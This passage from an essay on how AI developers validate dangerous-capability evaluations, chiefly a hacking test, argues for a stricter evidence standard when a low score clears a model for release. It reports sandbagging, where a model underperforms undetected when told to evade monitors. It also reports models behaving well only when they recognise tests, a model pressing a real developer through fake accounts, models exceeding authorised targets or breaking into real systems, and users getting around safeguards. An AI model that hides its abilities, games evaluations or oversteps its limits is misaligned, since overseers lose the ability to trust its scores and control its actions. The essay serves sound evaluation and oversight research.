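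Anthropic's search for such cases also produced a false clearance. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. After discovering that set, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

A low score is reassuring only if the model couldn't have done much better. For the strongest models, evaluators may not have tasks hard enough to find the limit of their abilities. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to get a quick upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR couldn't set an upper bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research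 projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

A test that is too easy is relatively safe, because a strong model will score high and so won't be cleared for release. But the developer then lacks the evidence it wanted. A test that makes a strong model look weak is more dangerous. This can happen because the testers' tools are poor or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

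OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when staff instructed it to evade their monitors. If Astra tried to do this covertly, the company wrote in a passage that Transformer quotes, "we would likely be unable to catch it." The evidence comes largely from tests with such instructions, so it shows that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it does so on its own. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions.

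To help validate a hacking evaluation, the developer could train a copy of the model on similar tasks. If the copy then scores much higher than the original, it may have learned a new skill or stopped hiding an old one. The developer might not be able to tell which, but it could base the release decision on the higher score.

Developers could also check how good their testers are. One team would train models to hide a known hacking skill, and another team, unaware of the training, would try to bring the skill out. If the second team failed in four cases out of ten, the developer would know to put little trust in low scores from that team's tests. Success would be weaker evidence about the team's reliability, since a model that learned to hide its skills on its own might hide them differently.

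### When a model recognises a test

In a test of hacking ability, it matters whether the model recognizes that it is being tested only if it responds by underperforming. Recognition matters more in tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model might follow the rules only when it expects someone to check.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. But the two organizations disagree about why the newer models improved, which could be because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training would make the newer models safer, while greater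 awareness would make the test less sensitive, and the real risk may be as high as before.

OpenAI tested Astra with an evaluation it built based on the Hugging Face breach, the incident that led the company to rewrite its safety rules. The evaluation tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, whereas Astra never did. The 48% is useful evidence that the test can detect this behaviour, but Astra's 0% might mean either that OpenAI has fixed the problem or that Astra recognised a scenario based on a well-known incident.

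Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised this in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which tests whether a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If the model recognised the tests, they could have been less sensitive.

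To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, evaluators need situations that the model treats as real. They could reuse tasks from ordinary work, or run the same task with and without signs that it is a test. But making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. In AISI's evaluation, a real developer came under pressure, and in Anthropic's, the models broke into real systems that their instructions had described as simulated.

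### Confirmation by outsiders

Outside reviewers can read a developer's argument, repeat its tests or design new ones, and each gives a different degree of confirmation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

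Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

In the terms of the hacking calculation, Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that the prior was low but not that the tests were sensitive. If models improve until one is capable of causing a catastrophe, the prior will be higher, and a clean result from the same tests will no longer be enough to support the same conclusion.

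METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Crossing it wouldn't make the models unsafe to release, but an early warning is a form of screening, and its value depends on someone noticing when a model crosses the threshold.

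Giving an outside evaluator more access doesn't always give readers more to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement, as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. METR does have less reason to want the models released.

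Outsiders can also apply one method to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. A shared method can show whether one company's evidence is weaker than the others', but a flaw in the method would affect the results for all four.

### When the model or the test changes

A change to the model can make its score, the test's validation, or both out of date. If the developer retrains version 4.20 slightly, the model needs a new score. The evidence that the test measures hacking probably still holds, just as the link between a gene and patients' outcomes may still hold after the assay changes. But if the developer builds a model that can hide its reasoning from monitors, the earlier evidence that testers can detect sandbagging may no longer apply.

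Reynolds makes a similar distinction between a changed model and a changed grader. A new version of the model may behave differently, while new instructions for an AI grader may produce different scores for the same behaviour. The developer needs fresh evidence about the model in the first case and about the grader in the second, but a record that lists only the latest score won't show which one changed.

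A small step from one model to the next can still bring a large change in risk. Anthropic's report acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A test that worked on ten earlier models could therefore fail on the eleventh, and the developer might not notice if the failure produced a reassuring score.

Thorough outside review also takes time. METR published its review of the research section on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. METR tested Mythos 5 before release, but deliberately used a small set of tasks. A company that releases models every few months may have to choose between a quick check of the new model and a careful review of an old one.

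### The hacking test at both uses

These invented requirements show how the grid applies to the hacking test under its two statements of use. One is for choosing which training versions specialists examine first, and the other is for deciding whether to release version 4.20.

| Kind of evidence | Screening | Release | Can developers meet the release requirement now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | A repeat run usually gives the same decision | At least five runs, with varied prompts and tools and a known margin of error | Yes |
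| Measuring hacking | Specialists consider the 40 programs relevant | Scores track other hacking tests more closely than programming tests | Mostly |
| Real outcomes | High-scoring versions usually give specialists more to find | The test flags enough dangerous reference models to show the required sensitivity | No |
| Full ability | Standard tools and ten attempts | Outside specialists can't raise the score much, even with a retrained copy | Partly, because sandbagging may go undetected |
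| Test recognition | Staff read a sample of transcripts | Results stay the same when the model takes the targets for real | Partly, because realistic tests can do harm |
| Outside confirmation | None, as specialists will examine the final version anyway | Outsiders run their own tests before release and can publish the evidence | Yes, if the developer allows it and there is time |
| After changes | Staff test each new version | Staff repeat the test after any change to the model, tools or access, and validate it again for a new kind of model | Partly, because it's hard to know when the old validation has expired |

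A developer could meet the screening requirements within weeks, mostly by running the test more often and asking specialists to check it. With enough money and willingness, it could also meet several of the release requirements, such as reporting a margin of error, comparing its test with others and giving outsiders more access.

Strong evidence in one row can't make up for a serious failure in another. In Caban's simple model, an evaluation that loses 30% of its valid signal through poor tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulation and 25% through poor grading keeps at most 42% of it (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rough guide, and couldn't measure the loss from grading for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups. But the same reasoning applies to the hacking test, where five runs and perfect scoring would mean little if the model had underperformed in all of them.

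### Why real outcomes are the hardest row

With the earlier figures, the test would have to flag 40 out of 40 independent dangerous models, or 415 out of 415 if a false clearance is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody has close to that many. If a developer had five and the test flagged them all, the developer could be 95% confident only that the test's sensitivity was at least 55%.

The few available reference models aren't ideal either. A model that has broken into real systems is clearly dangerous, but it may be far more skilled than one just above the threshold for being dangerous. Other models count as dangerous only because they did well on a hacking evaluation. Using them to validate a similar evaluation is partly circular, since a model that both evaluations underestimate would be left out of the reference set.

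Developers could make more reference models by training ordinary ones to hack or by removing their safeguards. But 40 copies of one base model, like the related versions in the earlier example, provide much less evidence than 40 separate models. Sharing models between companies would help more, but a company has good reason not to give a competitor its most dangerous model.

Waiting for real attacks wouldn't solve the problem. Severe attacks are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the tests work. Suppose developers wrongly cleared 40 dangerous models, each with an independent 2% chance of leading to a severe attack in its first year. There would still be a 45% chance of no severe attack that year.

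When a test flags a model, the developer adds safeguards or withholds it, which also prevents anyone from finding out whether the model would have led to an attack without those precautions. The CAST investigators could randomise patients because doctors didn't know whether the drugs helped or harmed, but no responsible company would release a randomly chosen half of its dangerous models to find out how many led to attacks.

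Researchers can instead measure an outcome that comes before the harm. They could ask people with different levels of skill to attack a copy of a hospital's network, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and count the successful break-ins. This would be much closer to a real attack than a test on 40 separate programs, and they could repeat it with every new model. But a break-in on a copied network is itself a surrogate endpoint. It doesn't measure whether defenders would notice the attack, whether criminals would be willing to carry it out, or how much damage would follow.

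## Whether release evaluations should face a stricter standard

In the grid for the hacking test, every requirement is stricter for release than for screening, and developers can't yet meet the release requirement on real outcomes. Insisting on that requirement could therefore keep useful models off the market, or lead developers to drop imperfect tests that still catch some dangerous models. A stricter standard makes sense only if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than these effects.

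### Both mistakes cost more at release

The higher stakes of release are not quite enough to justify a stricter standard, though they are the usual argument for one. In the hacking calculation, the sensitivity a test needs depends on the ratio of the harm from a false clearance to the harm from a false alarm, and both harms are greater at release. A false alarm during screening wastes a few days of specialists' time, while one at release can lose the company months of sales and deprive customers of a useful product.

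Suppose that in screening, a false clearance is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. With the earlier prior of 10% and specificity of 80%, the test can miss up to 72% of dangerous models. If both mistakes are 100 times as bad at release as in screening, the ratio is still 10, so the test needs to be no more sensitive than before. But if a false alarm is 100 times as bad as in screening and a false clearance is 10,000 times as bad, the ratio rises to 1,000 and the test can miss only 0.7%.

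The harm from clearing a dangerous model is likely to grow faster than the harm from holding back a safe one, because it is harder to reverse. A company that wrongly holds back a safe model can release it a month later, once better tests have cleared it. But it may be unable to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and it can't withdraw the model if it has published the weights.

Delaying a release can still do damage, for example if the model would have helped hospitals find flaws in their own networks. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, consider both the mistake of delaying a safe model and that of releasing a dangerous one. They add that people may stop trusting an overly strict evaluation and ignore it when a real danger appears.

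### What educational testers require

Educational testers reached a similar principle independently of the drug regulators. Three American organisations of researchers and psychologists have jointly published standards for tests of people since 1966. Under the current edition, AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), a test needs to be more precise as the consequences of a decision grow. A decision that is hard to reverse, such as rejecting someone from a professional school, calls for more precision. Less precision may be enough if other information will confirm the decision or people can easily correct a mistake.

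These are much the same considerations the Biomarkers Consortium uses, but the passage is about whether a test gives consistent scores. A test with a wrong answer key can be perfectly consistent, because the same answers are marked wrongly every time. The passage therefore supports a stricter standard for repeatability, but stricter validation against real outcomes needs a separate argument.

Drawing on earlier work by Koretz and Hamilton, Ho and Polikoff (2025) argue in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that evidence collected when little depends on a school test can't justify using the test to hold schools to account. Once the test has consequences, teachers may coach pupils for it or neglect subjects it doesn't cover, and some people cheat. Scores can then rise without pupils having learned any more.

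AI developers could do something similar without meaning to cheat. Suppose version 4.20 breaks into six of the 40 programs, and staff then train it to refuse or fail at the techniques it used. Its score falls to two, which is low enough to count in favour of release, but it may still break into other programs as easily as before. While staff used the test only for screening, they had no reason to train a model this way. All the evidence that the test worked could therefore come from a period when nobody was trying to lower the score.

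Using a test to decide on release can make the test less accurate, so the developer needs new evidence even if the old evidence was excellent. This is true however serious a mistake would be. Ho and Polikoff also object to validating a test for a modest purpose and leaving its later users to worry about accountability. They want testers to plan for the likely high-stakes use from the start. A developer designing a screening test could likewise keep some tasks secret from the staff who train the models, in case executives later want to use the score to decide on release.

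Allowing retakes can also weaken a standard. In the 1970s, many American states began to require pupils to pass a minimum competency test to graduate, but they set low pass marks and allowed many attempts. According to Ho and Polikoff, one scholar described the tests as "legislated as a lion but implemented as a lamb". Suppose a hacking test flags a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the developer can run it three times and keep the best result, the model's chance of passing rises from 10% to about 27%, assuming the runs are independent.

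### Calls for stronger evidence about AI

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) argues that existing evaluations are too few and too weak for the high-stakes decisions that depend on them. Apollo builds evaluations and would benefit from more spending on them, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's alignment tests two years later support the argument. Apollo also expects evaluations to face more challenges as the stakes rise. If a result could delay a valuable product by months, the developer has a reason to attack the test, and might even do so in court. Caban's proposal, which requires closer agreement between graders when a score is used to decide deployment, is one of the few to quantify a stricter standard.

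The most developed proposal is about decisions that affect individuals. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) discuss an employer whose AI system predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. Even if the system is accurate, the employer could wrongly read a short predicted stay as a sign of laziness and reject the applicant. People also leave jobs because of poor conditions or better offers. The paper therefore proposes that the institution should put together a "Validity Case", which links each claim it makes about people to the evidence for it and the uses that evidence permits. If the evidence falls short, the institution has to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made.

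Mukundan and colleagues rate the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the consequences. They also count a benefit that depends on an AI system's conclusion only to the extent that the evidence supports that conclusion. The FDA's sliding rule is more lenient, because a large expected benefit can lower the evidence required. Applied to AI releases, the stricter rule would stop a developer from using the benefits version 4.20 would bring if it were safe to excuse weak evidence of its safety. This extends their argument, which they base on individual dignity, autonomy and privacy.

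### High stakes don't make every requirement higher

In *Stakes in Testing*, the testing specialists Tannenbaum and Kane (2019) object to classifying tests as high-stakes or low-stakes. They argue that people take a "high-stakes" label to mean that a test must meet a high standard on every measure of quality. Testers can then spend money on evidence that hardly matters and neglect the evidence they need. Tannenbaum and Kane would instead describe the particular consequences of using a test and choose the evidence to match.

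Two release decisions can call for different evidence even when both could be very serious. Customers can use version 4.20 only through the developer's service, so the developer doesn't need to know how well the model would hack after a criminal retrained it. That would be one of the most important things to find out if the developer planned to publish the weights.

The principle survives this objection, but the standard should be stricter for the rows of the grid where a mistake could lead to a false clearance. Raising the standard equally for every row would be expensive, and even if each requirement were sensible, meeting them all could take so long that the model or test would be out of date by the time the developer finished.

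### When nobody checks a screening result

A rule that applied only to "release evaluations" would be easy to avoid. A developer could run a quick automated test, call it a screen, send only the models it flags to specialists, and release the rest without further testing. As the two-stage calculation showed, the screen would then have to be as sensitive as the release decision requires.

So the standard has to depend on what happens after a low score, whatever the developer calls the test. If a low score ends the testing, it is a ground for release. Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding how the result will be used before anyone designs the evaluation. They would ask whether the decision-maker will rely on the result alone, and whether experts will examine it or an automatic system will deliver a verdict.

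A developer that can't send every model to specialists could send a random sample of those that pass its screen. In the earlier example, the screen passes 730 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Examining 73 of them at random would uncover one dangerous model on average, with about a 35% chance of finding none. That is poor protection, but over several years the developer would learn roughly how many dangerous models its screen misses, which it could not otherwise find out.

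The objection defeats a rule based on labels, but not the principle that the evidence required of a test should match the stakes of the decision it supports. It even extends that principle to some inexpensive tests that developers now treat as routine, which would have to meet the stricter standard.

### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

A model that breaks into 20 well-protected programs has shown that it can, unless the scoring was wrong or the model had already seen the answers. If it breaks into none, a developer who concludes that it lacks the ability must also assume that the test would have brought the ability out. Apollo Research warns that "absence of evidence is not (strict) evidence of absence", but accepts that a low score is some evidence. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure how hard they tried to bring out an ability, or to put an upper limit on what a model can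 do.

A test can therefore be good enough to raise an alarm and useless for giving a clearance. Suppose a test catches only half of the dangerous models but wrongly flags just 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, it gives these results:

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 45 | 53% |
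| Passed | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

Before the test, each model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. A flag raises that chance to more than half, which is ample reason for extra security and more testing. A pass lowers it only to 5.5%, far above the 1% threshold that applies when a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer mainly needs evidence of specificity to trust a flag and evidence of sensitivity to trust a pass.

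More testing of the same kind may not help. Mukundan and colleagues point out that if two explanations predict exactly the same observations, no amount of those observations can show which is true. A low score could mean that version 4.20 can't hack or that it is hiding the ability. If both would produce the same score on every run, a hundred runs would distinguish them no better than one. The developer then needs a different kind of evidence, or a decision that would be acceptable under either explanation. Extra monitoring might be acceptable under both, but release without protections would not be.

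But an alarm can also have serious consequences. If a regulator bans a model permanently because of one flag, the company can fairly ask how often flagged models are safe. With the test in the table, nearly half are. The evidence needed for an alarm should depend on what the alarm leads to. Very little evidence is enough for a two-week pause to run more tests, as with OpenAI's first result for Astra, but a permanent ban needs much more.

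The most useful refinement is to apply the strict standard when someone relies on a low score to permit something. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a high score because the test hasn't met that standard.

### The default when no test is good enough

The FDA can demand strong evidence before accepting bone density as a trial endpoint because companies can instead run a larger trial and count fractures. An AI developer without a validated test has no such alternative, because it can't ethically release a dangerous model to see what happens. A high standard might therefore leave the developer with no usable test, and the outcome would then depend on whether the default is to release the model or hold it back.

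The original hacking test has a sensitivity of 90%, just short of the 92.7% that the release decision requires. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, with a false alarm counted as 1 unit of loss and a false clearance as 99.

| What the developer does | Dangerous models released | Safe models withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases every model | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
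| Releases only models that pass the test | 10 | 180 | 1,170 |
| Withholds every model | 0 | 900 | 900 |

A strict standard makes people safer if developers hold models back by default, but much less safe if they release by default. In the first case, rejecting the inadequate test lowers the total loss from 1,170 to 900. In the second, rejecting it raises the loss to 9,900, because nobody catches the 90 dangerous models that it would have flagged.

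This objection defeats the simplest version of the principle, under which nobody may use a test for a release decision until it meets the standard. A developer could use that rule to ignore a worrying score. The principle avoids this problem if it applies only when a test is used to clear a model for release. Developers would then have to act on a worrying score from a test that falls short of the standard, but couldn't treat a pass on that test as sufficient grounds for release.

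A default of withholding models that pass an imperfect test would hold back many safe ones, since the 900 withheld models in the last row are all safe. A developer could still release a model whose chance of being dangerous was below 1% even before testing, such as a small model much weaker than others already in use. The default matters for models that might plausibly be dangerous.

The default in the United States is mostly release, because no federal law requires developers to get approval. In 2024 Apollo predicted that companies and governments would make these decisions with whatever evaluations they had, without waiting for better ones. A stricter standard for tests would do little to change this default unless someone also had the power to hold a model back. If the standard were so strict that it blocked every new model, politicians might well weaken it, as the states did with their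 competency tests.

### Other ways to learn what a model would do

The comparison with drugs is a little too pessimistic, because researchers can measure some effects of AI directly in people, as in the proposed randomised trial of attacks on a copy of a hospital's network. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out which conclusions such a trial supports. Random assignment can show that access to the model caused a difference, but not that the difference would be the same for other people, other tasks or another version of the model.

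The guidelines also distinguish the effect of being offered the model from the effect of using it. Suppose half of the volunteers with access never use the model, and the other half succeed 20 percentage points more often as a result of using it. The average gain for the whole group is only 10 points. A developer deciding on release should give more weight to the 20-point gain, because a criminal who wants the model's help will use it.

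A trial like this is slow, and a new model may need its own trial. But it gives a developer a way to try to meet a strict standard, much as the fracture trial does for a drug company.

Developers can also make a release easier to reverse. The testing Standards accept less precision when mistakes are easy to correct, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. The developer might first offer version 4.20 to a few hundred vetted customers, watch how they use it and widen access later. As with accelerated approval, weaker evidence is defensible only if the later check happens. That check must also be able to detect the harm, and vetted customers are unlikely to include many criminals. A developer can't withdraw published weights, so publishing them should face the strictest standard.

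### The dispute over evidence before regulation

Choosing a default also means deciding who has to prove what, and AI policy researchers disagree about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, governments can act early on limited evidence and risk holding back innovation, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late.

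Some people want strong evidence of danger before governments impose costly rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites several statements of this view from 2024. Members of Congress and Governor Gavin Newsom opposed a California bill because it dealt with harms that nobody had yet observed. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, wrote that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" rules.

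Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, and that tobacco and oil companies used the same argument to delay regulation. Much of the evidence about AI also belongs to the companies that regulation would affect, so governments may never get the proof if they need it before they can require disclosure.

Both sides want good evidence for high-stakes decisions, but they have different decisions in mind. One side means the decision to restrict a model, which lets developers release models until someone proves they are dangerous. The other side means the decision to release a model, so the developer must first prove it is safe. A stricter standard for clearances reflects the second view and is therefore not neutral between the two.

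Casper and colleagues partly resolve this by separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, though not always a decisive one. For the second kind, which includes requirements for risk assessments and incident reports, they treat it as a reason to act now. A law requiring developers to publish how they validated each release test would be a rule of the second kind, so their reasoning supports it more strongly than a ban on release without a validated test, which would be a rule of the first kind.

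Disclosure is less disputed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the seventeen researchers also called for evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, but complain that the researchers gave regulators no particular role in these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise argues that policymakers can help research on AI risks by setting up systems for developers to report evidence.

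The default could also vary with the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is now robust evidence of some harms, including those from cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence for others comes from models, laboratory studies and theory. The objection that nobody has observed the harm is weaker for hacking than it was in 2024, but it still has some force for dangers that might come from future abilities. Weak evidence of harm isn't evidence of safety, so it can't settle which default is right for those dangers.

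### Setting the standard for the whole safety argument

A developer might answer that the standard should apply to the whole argument that a release is safe, because nobody releases a model on the basis of a single test and developers also rely on monitoring, limits on users and refusals. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* gives this view some support. It summarizes the international report as concluding that managing the risks will take several layers of safeguards and a society better able to cope when those safeguards fail.

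Safeguards can greatly reduce the evidence a test needs. Suppose a false clearance would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm. The ratio would fall to about 100, and the developer would need the hacking test to flag about 40 independent dangerous models without a miss, instead of about 415.

But a low score is often the reason for leaving the safeguards out. Under the release statement for version 4.20, the company could release the model "without special protections against hacking". Those protections then wouldn't be there to limit the damage if the test were wrong. So when the developer decides how accurate the test must be, it can count only the safeguards that stay in place whatever the score, such as monitoring that covers every customer.

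The developer also needs a way to judge the whole argument. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the field has no stable scientific consensus and that new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management methods. If reviewers can't agree on how to combine a hacking score, a monitoring system and a promise to act on incidents, a developer could hide one weak test in a long, impressive argument. Reviewers can use the influence rating in V&V 40 to ask whether the release would still be acceptable if the test were wrong. If it wouldn't, the test has to meet nearly the full standard by itself.

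So the objection moves the standard from the individual test to the release as a whole. The developer sets the acceptable risk for the release, then works out how accurate each test has to be from how much the argument for release depends on it. A company that kept strong protections on version 4.20 for every customer could use a fairly rough hacking test, but it would need much better evidence that the protections work.

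Evidence that a safeguard works may be easier to collect, because dangerous reference models are scarce but attempts to get around a safeguard are easy to run. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That bound does not cover users who try different methods. Apollo observed in 2024 that users had got around the protections on almost every recent model within hours or days of release, although the developers had presumably tested those protections first.
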